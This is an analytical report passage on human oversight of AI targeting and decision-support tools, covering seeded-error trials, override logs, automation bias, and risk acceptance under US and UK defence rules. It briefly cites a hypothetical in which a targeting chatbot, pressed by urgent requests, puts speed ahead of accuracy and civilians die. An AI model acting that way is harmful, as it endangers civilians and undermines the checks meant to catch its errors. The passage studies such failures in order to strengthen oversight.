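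The calculation assumes that every error is an independent test. Ten reviewers who see 30 errors each provide less evidence than 300 reviewers who see one each, because a careless reviewer tends to miss several. If the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, 300 errors split evenly among ten reviewers provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones. Splitting them among thirty reviewers raises that number to about 158.

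The seeded errors also have to cover the kinds that matter. A perfect score on 300 pictures of trucks labelled as tanks would not show that reviewers can spot an outdated record, an enemy decoy or a phone that has changed hands. To claim the 1 percent limit for each of these, a programme needs about 300 seeded errors of each kind. Few programmes will manage that, so many will have to accept a weaker claim. A programme could truthfully record in its hazard log that reviewers caught 45 of 50 outdated records, and keep the probability of a miss correspondingly high.

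### What logs from real operations add

Operational logs record the mistakes the software makes in real use, at the real pace of work. They can show whether reviewers spend less time per target after midnight, whether one unit rejects five times as many nominations as another, and whether anyone opens the photographs. If the override rate drops from 7 percent to 1 percent in three months, a supervisor has reason to find out whether the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking.

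A useful override log would record the software version, what the reviewer saw, which other evidence they opened, how long the decision took, and the reason for it. It should also include approvals, since automation bias shows up there, and count overridden warnings separately from rejected nominations. No override log from a targeting system appears to be public, so outsiders can't compare what reviewers do in trials with what they do in war.

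Even a complete log usually doesn't show what the target actually was. An explosion can destroy the documents and equipment that would have identified a building, and the attacker may not control the ground, which makes it hard to search the site. Damage assessments often confirm that a bomb destroyed the intended building but don't cover whether it should have been a target. If staff reject a nominated target, they may never find out whether it was a clinic or a command post.

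A unit can partly fill this gap by giving random samples of approved and rejected targets to analysts who have fresh evidence and do not know the original decision. The samples need to be large, though. The analysts would expect to find two wrong targets among 100 of reviewer A's approvals and five among 100 of reviewer B's, a difference that could easily be missed by chance. They would need about 640 approvals from each reviewer to detect it reliably.

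Seeded errors distinguish the two reviewers much faster. With only ten of them, A would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least three, while B would have a 3 percent chance. Audits remain necessary because the organisers choose the seeded errors and may not think of the ones the software makes. A sensible programme would use the auditors' findings to design the next set of seeded errors.

Planting false targets in live work is dangerous because a reviewer who misses one passes it on towards a strike. The system would have to remove every planted target automatically before anyone assigns a weapon, and engineers would have to log and test that safeguard. Planting them in a copy of yesterday's target list avoids the danger, but reviewers may guess that they are being tested.

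### Which changes help people catch errors

The best evidence for a particular change comes from outside the military. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which "cognitive forcing functions", features that make users think before they accept a recommendation, reduced overreliance on AI advice when people planned healthy meals. For example, the software might show its advice only after users have had time to think, or only on request.

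An analyst could likewise examine the photographs and record what the building appears to be before seeing the software's label. This would take time, and it would help little if the photographs were out of date. The analyst might also still defer to the label. Participants in the drone experiments made their own choice before the robot gave its opinion, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed.

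A 2025 review, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to question and independently verify the output. Explanations are less dependable. The review found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A line such as "matches known launch sites" may reassure an analyst without giving her anything to check. A link to the report behind the match would give her a date and a source to check.

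Making software less humanlike seems to make people only slightly less likely to defer to it. In the online drone experiment, people reversed their identification in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed text, compared with 67.9 percent for a talking humanoid. Even so, removing a chatty personality from a targeting tool would take almost no effort.

Some recommendations rest on interviews or case studies. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted clearer responsibilities, more information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and a chance to consult colleagues.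 These requests are sensible, but the workshops did not measure whether granting them improved error detection. The earlier report on Patriot and Aegis by Kahn and colleagues also recommends changes to training, design and organisational processes, based on accidents involving air defence, airliners and Tesla cars.

There is even less evidence that training helps. The cadet study compared people who already differed in many ways, and Hawley's research on Patriot crews explains why poor training is dangerous but doesn't measure how much a better course would help. No published experiment appears to have shown that a change to the interface or training helped serving targeting staff catch more seeded errors.

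A military could test a change to a decision aid fairly cheaply by randomly assigning crews to the old or new version and giving them the same seeded errors. Under the usual statistical conventions, it would need about 80 independent errors per version to detect an improvement in the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent, and nearly 1,500 to detect one from 60 to 65 percent. A small trial can therefore detect a large improvement, but finding none doesn't prove that the change is useless.

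### When distrust costs lives

People can also reject a machine that is right, and Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of this algorithm aversion. Commanders also reportedly bypassed a computer's warnings before Minab, though perhaps to save time rather than out of distrust. In both cases, more deference to the machine might have saved civilians.

Some users distrust a machine before it has failed. The War Zone reported that in an American test several years ago, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice in military moral dilemmas, several participants said they did not trust a computer's moral judgement even when its advice matched their own view. What people say about a machine may not reliably predict whether they follow it under pressure,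 but such distrust could lead a crew to ignore a correct warning that civilians are present.

The harm from each kind of error depends on the task. Compared with approving every nomination, reviewer A prevents 30 wrong strikes and rejects 38 valid targets. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as losing or delaying a valid one, which is easy to accept for most planned strikes. Reviewer B rejects 19 valid targets for every wrong strike prevented, so the same military could reasonably decide that B does more harm than good.

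Suppose instead that the 1,000 nominations are missile alerts on a warship, of which 950 are real missiles and 50 are friendly aircraft. At the same error rates, reviewer A would save 30 aircraft but let 38 missiles through, and a single missile can kill far more people than a fighter jet carries. No ship would face that many alerts, but a false-rejection rate of 4 percent could be unacceptable on a warship, though it would be a minor nuisance for staff checking buildings a week before a strike.

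Training against overreliance should include cases in which the software is right but looks wrong. If a course raises the share of software errors that trainees catch from 60 to 80 percent, but also raises the share of correct recommendations they reject from 4 to 20 percent, trainees may just have learned to reject more recommendations.

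## Who accepts the remaining risk and what they sign

Trials reduce risk but don't remove it, so a named official has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and record that decision. This is called risk acceptance. Signing forces the official to look at the evidence first and lets investigators find out later what the official knew, though it does not make the system safer.

### Who signs in the United States

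The American safety standard grades hazards but doesn't name the officials who accept the risk. The Pentagon's acquisition instructions do that, according to the scope statement in GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A briefing from NDIA (2015) quotes the version of those instructions then in force.

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | The user's representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency | Must formally agree first |
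| Serious | An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Must formally agree first |
| Medium and Low | Programme manager | Takes part, but need not formally agree |

The standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires the representative to take part throughout the system's life. When a programme fields a system, the representative is a command or agency formally designated to speak for the users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The standard also puts the representative at the same level as the accepting official, so the representative does not have to refuse someone of higher rank.

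The outdated target record in the earlier log entry was a High risk, so an acquisition executive would have to sign for it. If an engineer had measured the same risk per hourly ranking, the rating could have been low enough for the programme manager to sign instead.

Some of these posts are changing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace programme executive officers. In January 2026 the Air Force began its part of the overhaul, which Air Force Materiel Command describes as a move from a "compliance-based process" to one that puts speed of delivery first. The new portfolio executives are the obvious choice to accept Serious risks, but it is unclear whether the reform changes who has the authority to accept risk at any level. A programme can settle this by naming the post and the person in its safety plan.

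### Fielding a system and using it in an operation

Accepting a risk, fielding a system and using it in an operation are separate decisions, often made by different people. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.02* (2015) assigned approval of major programmes to a "milestone decision authority", who was the under secretary for acquisition unless he delegated the role. Once a system is in service, an operational commander decides where to use it, against whom and at what pace.

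A risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, according to a 2012 NDIA briefing. Suppose an executive accepts the risk of a target-ranking program for a staff that spends 20 minutes on each of 30 targets a day. A commander who then uses it on 1,000 targets in a day, at 20 seconds each, is outside those conditions and needs a new acceptance. But the standard binds the programme office, and the commander may never have seen the conditions.

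A written authorisation for each operation could close this gap if it repeated the conditions of the risk acceptance. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown's CSET, similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision support system.

The official who signs also needs evidence about the AI itself. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical "Targeting AI" programme. The rules explicitly covered AI testing only when combined with supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A programme that followed only the core testing guidance could therefore give the official a complete file with little information about how the AI fails.

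### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The rules explicitly cover both AI in decision support and software that recognises objects in surveillance images. The ministry defines AI broadly enough to include expert systems with hand-written rules.

Every use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who approves the project.

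| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committees for requirements and investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The service or organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

According to a resource page on *JSP 936*, the criteria for choosing a rating are in Part 2, which the public can't read, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tool that nominates people for attack would be rated Major or Severe. The directive does single out AI in "kinetic effects" (the use of physical force) for special attention.

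The rating can understate the risk in targeting because it is based on the residual risk, which the directive defines as the risk if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". Suppose a program wrongly nominates two targets in every 1,000 and the ministry intends analysts to catch 90 percent of the errors. The rating would be based on 0.2 wrong strikes per 1,000 targets. If hurried analysts catch only 30 percent, the figure is 1.4, seven times as high. A junior official could then approve the tool because of a safeguard that nobody has tested. The directive requires a good deal of testing elsewhere, but it would be safer to give a human check no credit in the rating until a trial has measured how many errors it catches.

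JSP 936 also allows project teams to argue that AI is acceptable if its risk is no greater than that of the people or system it replaces, and gives route planning as an example. For targeting, the comparison has to include the number of targets as well as the error rate.

Several people share responsibility for a project:

- **The Senior Responsible Owner** runs the project and must report medium- or high-risk AI to the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). These two words do not match the directive's own five ratings.
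- **The RAISO** makes sure that the organisation has proper governance for AI. When a system moves from developers to an operational command, the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it.
- **An ethics manager**, with independent ethics assurance, should be part of large or risky projects, but the directive only recommends this.
- **The organisation's executive board** sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of assurance, which needs auditable evidence.

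The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations had a RAISO by October 2025. It describes the job as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs do not certify systems or answer for their deployment, and project owners manage most risks locally, escalating the significant ones. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires a RAISO to accept the risk of a system on handover. An officer who does not assess systems can't usefully accept a risk without relying on someone who does, so the record should name that person too.

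The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", and the ministry is still some way from it. In the 2025 report, every organisation's biggest problem was finding enough qualified people. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight kinds of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, calls for contracts that reflect how AI works. The ministry has issued an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to the whole life of a system.

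The UK Ministry of Defence was also considering a wider refresh of its policy in December 2025, according to its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Panel members wanted more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI, and better ways for people to disagree with a machine. One suggestion was to track where different AI systems had informed many smaller actions and how people had checked them. No version of JSP 936 later than November 2024 seems to be public, though the ministry promised to review it at least every two years.

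### Software that only advises

American rules on autonomy in weapons may not cover decision support software that sits outside a weapon system. Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets, but only as part of a weapon system. It therefore covers a program that ranks targets inside a missile battery, but probably not one that does so on a headquarters computer.

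Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break their legal obligations. Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software is a "means or method of warfare", according to Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague. Kwik assumes in the paper that it is.

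Kwik treats the two alike because unpredictable behaviour threatens legal compliance in both. The difference between them also shrinks when staff approve every recommendation. A formal review would require somebody to ask for an error rate before the first strike.

One argument against extending weapons reviews to targeting programs is that the same rule could cover weather forecasts, maps and spreadsheets, which also influence attacks. Few states review even ordinary weapons. Reviews would also catch less than their supporters hope. They assess whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances, and staff could use almost any targeting program lawfully if they checked its output well enough. Lavender's reported problems, for instance, lay largely in its threshold, its training data and the 20-second check. Passing a review might even make a program seem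 more trustworthy than it was.

A sensible compromise is to base the rule on what the software does. States could require a review of any program that can put a person or object on a target list, change a target's rank or status, or give an all-clear that staff rely on. This would cover tools like Lavender and Maven, as their users described them, but not weather forecasting software. The review should set conditions of use and require a measured error rate, because a finding of "lawful" alone would provide little information about either.

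### Civilian-harm policy and the safety file

The Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike. The plan led to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and the specialist teams in commands. In December 2023 the Pentagon made the policy permanent in DoD Instruction 3000.17, which requires commands and officials to reduce civilian harm, assess reports of it and respond to it.

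It is unclear how far either document still governs what commands do. The staffing cuts before Minab removed most of the people who carried out the work.

Neither document appears to require a programme office to put the risk of civilian deaths in a system's hazard log. The closest link is the safety standard's 2023 amendment, which grew out of the plan. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page commits the department to "mitigating risk to civilians from harm", but that commitment doesn't specify what an engineer should record.

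Programmes already have to log hazards to civilians if a mistaken strike counts as a mishap. The Pentagon could settle whether it does by adding one sentence to the standard that lists target misidentification as an example of a mishap.

### What a sound acceptance record contains

The record below continues the invented example of the rocket store that became a clinic. In this version, the programme has added the block on old records. All figures are illustrative.

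| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The target database lists a clinic as a rocket store, which could lead to the unintentional death of civilians |
| Risk | High: about a 2 percent chance of at least one wrong strike in a campaign of 1,000 targets |
| Evidence | An audit found 1 record in 500 wrong. Analysts caught 45 of 50 outdated records in a trial. The block stopped nine in ten of the wrong records |
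| Conditions of use | Release 4.3; planned strikes only; at least 20 minutes per target; a recent image from outside the database; the block switched on |
| Untested conditions | Night shifts, towns that people have fled, enemy decoys, loss of the outside images |
| Alternative | What the staff would do without the tool, and the error rate of that method |
| Signatory | Name and post of the acquisition executive; agreement of the user's representative; any dissent, in the dissenter's own words |
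| Expiry | After 90 days or 1,000 targets, whichever comes first |
| Events that reopen it | A new release or ranking threshold; a bulk change to the target records; a new region; a faster pace or fewer analysts; a wrong strike or near miss |

With 45 of 50 errors caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 78 and 97 percent. At 78 percent, the chance of a wrong strike in the campaign would be about 4 percent instead of 2.

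Commanders may get the most use from the list of untested conditions. A commander who knows that nobody tested the tool at night can add a second analyst to the night shift. Without the list, she would reasonably assume the approval covered night use.

A risk acceptance needs an expiry date because conditions change even if the software doesn't. If 1 building in 1,000 changes its use each month and nobody updates the records, a database with 2 wrong records per 1,000 will have about 5 after three months. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) includes "evidence currency", the idea that test results stay valid, among the assumptions that AI agents challenge. Neither the American standard nor JSP 936 appears to set an expiry date for an acceptance.

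### Why an update should reopen the record

A data update can change the risk even if the code stays the same. Suppose an official accepts the risk of using a database with 10,000 records, of which 20 are wrong. Staff then import 5,000 records from an old survey, and 100 of those are wrong. The database now has 120 wrong records out of 15,000, or 1 in 125, which is four times the rate the official accepted.

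JSP 936 requires testers to check both old and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. Like the American standard, it counts data as part of the software, so this rule arguably also covers a large change to the target records.

The person who accepts the risk can underestimate it after a software update, even one that reduces errors. Suppose a program makes ten errors per 1,000 targets, and reviewers catch the nine obvious ones, leaving one wrong strike. If engineers then fix those nine, the remaining error is the one reviewers miss, so there is still one wrong strike per 1,000 targets. Applying the old catch rate of 90 percent to the new error rate would give a prediction of 0.1. The catch rate applies only to a particular group of reviewers working with a particular version of the software, so a new version needs a new trial.

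Target records change every day, and nobody can repeat the whole acceptance that often. Kwik sees the same difficulty in legal reviews of AI that keeps learning, because the changes are small and gradual and no single one clearly triggers a new review. A programme can set the trigger in advance. For example, staff could check 1,000 random records a month and reopen the acceptance if they find six or more errors. Each check would have a less than 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm at the accepted error rate of 1 in 500, and about an 80 percent chance of detecting the problem after the bad import above. Imports above a certain size could reopen the acceptance automatically.

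### Learning from failures

Some failures only appear in use. Kwik gives two invented cases in which the militaries had tested the systems properly and nobody was reckless. In one, drones kill civilians because the pattern on their traditional clothing confuses the software from a certain camera angle. In the other, officers under pressure write urgent requests to a targeting chatbot, which responds by putting speed ahead of accuracy.

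He accepts that the first such accident may be unavoidable, but argues that a military should take all feasible steps to prevent a repeat. Under his framework, lawyers and testers review a system again as information arrives, and commanders watch for new problems and respond to them during deployment. He offers this as good practice and does not claim that the law already requires it.

The argument for pooling information is convincing because if a flaw causes one wrong strike in each of 20 platoons, every platoon sees only a single tragic accident. Someone who reads all 20 reports can see a pattern, and perhaps could have seen it after reading the third.

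The proposal depends on someone discovering the errors, which is often the hardest part. In Kwik's chatbot case, an outside organisation reveals the deaths after a month of use. A military that does not investigate who died in its strikes will learn nothing from its review meetings, however often it holds them. The proposal also relies on good faith, as Kwik says, and does not prevent the first deaths. It therefore works as an addition to testing before deployment, but a military could use it as an excuse to test less.

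Probasco and colleagues propose that each unit have a Responsible AI officer, who would record software flaws and user mistakes, much as units already report mishaps, and pass them to a higher authority. They also propose that units be certified regularly and that operators involved in lethal operations have to pass exams. The UK Ministry of Defence has endorsed the idea of unit officers and says early examples have worked well, though it gives no figures. Units could also start before doctrine is updated, and the article in The Cove includes five draft procedures for them.

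Incident records are hard to interpret without knowing how much each unit used the software and how willing it was to report errors. A unit with 12 reports may be safer than one with none, because its staff look for errors. The forms should include the number of targets processed and any near misses, such as when an analyst spotted a clinic in time. An officer whose promotion depends on the commander may hesitate to report the commander's mistake, so officers need a way to report outside the unit.

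An incident report should also go automatically to whoever signed the risk acceptance, who would then have to confirm, restrict or withdraw that acceptance within a fixed time. The Gettysburg's crew recorded the ship's IFF faults, and an analyst logged the changes at Minab, but no one reassessed the risk as a result.

### Secrecy, speed and the commander's freedom

An enemy could learn how to defeat the software from a full acceptance record, because the record lists untested conditions and known weaknesses. That is a good reason to classify the record, but the next commander, inspectors and cleared members of a legislature could still read it. Governments could also publish totals, which Britain's 2025 report does not include, such as the number of targeting systems at each risk level and the number of expired acceptances.

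Requiring a signed acceptance of risk slows targeting less than it might seem to, because one acceptance covers many strikes. If a record took 100 hours to prepare and covered 1,000 targets, that would be six minutes per target, nearly all of it spent before the fighting. Commanders would still need a faster procedure for emergencies, which could be to extend an expired acceptance for 72 hours by giving a written reason and sending a message to the original signatory.

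A more serious problem is that officials might sign as automatically as some analysts approve targets. An inspector could test the officials by submitting a file with a deliberate gap, such as a missing trial, and seeing who notices.

Commanders routinely accept risk, and refusing a tool can also lead to deaths. If troops are under fire and the slower method takes an hour, a commander may be right to use software outside its tested conditions. That choice should remain with the commander, and the record should show what the commander knew and who agreed. JSP 936 allows trade-offs between ethical risk and military need, as long as the RAISO ensures that the risks are identified and managed. But signing for the risk does not remove the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

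### People who bear the risk without signing

Neither the acquisition executive nor the user's representative is likely to be among the people harmed. The representative speaks for the operators of a system, who are often not the people it endangers. Patriot's operators were soldiers, but its missiles killed airmen from the Royal Air Force and the U.S. Navy. A fairly simple remedy for fratricide is to require that the services whose aircraft fly within range also agree to the risk. The U.S. Air Force in effect took that power in 2003, when it stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission.

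Civilians in a war zone can't agree to the risk, and many live under the enemy's government. JSP 936 requires projects to identify everyone a system could affect, including civilians, and to assess the effects on them. This is useful, but the assessors still work for the ministry.

The best practical substitute for civilians' consent is probably a civilian-protection specialist who must either agree to any Serious or High risk to civilians or record a dissent that goes to the next level of command. The specialist would need to report outside the programme and have enough staff to examine the evidence. One person at Central Command lacked that staff. Civilians still would not have consented, but compensation that doesn't depend on proving a crime, as Crootof proposes, would at least move some of the cost from the victims to the government that accepted the risk.
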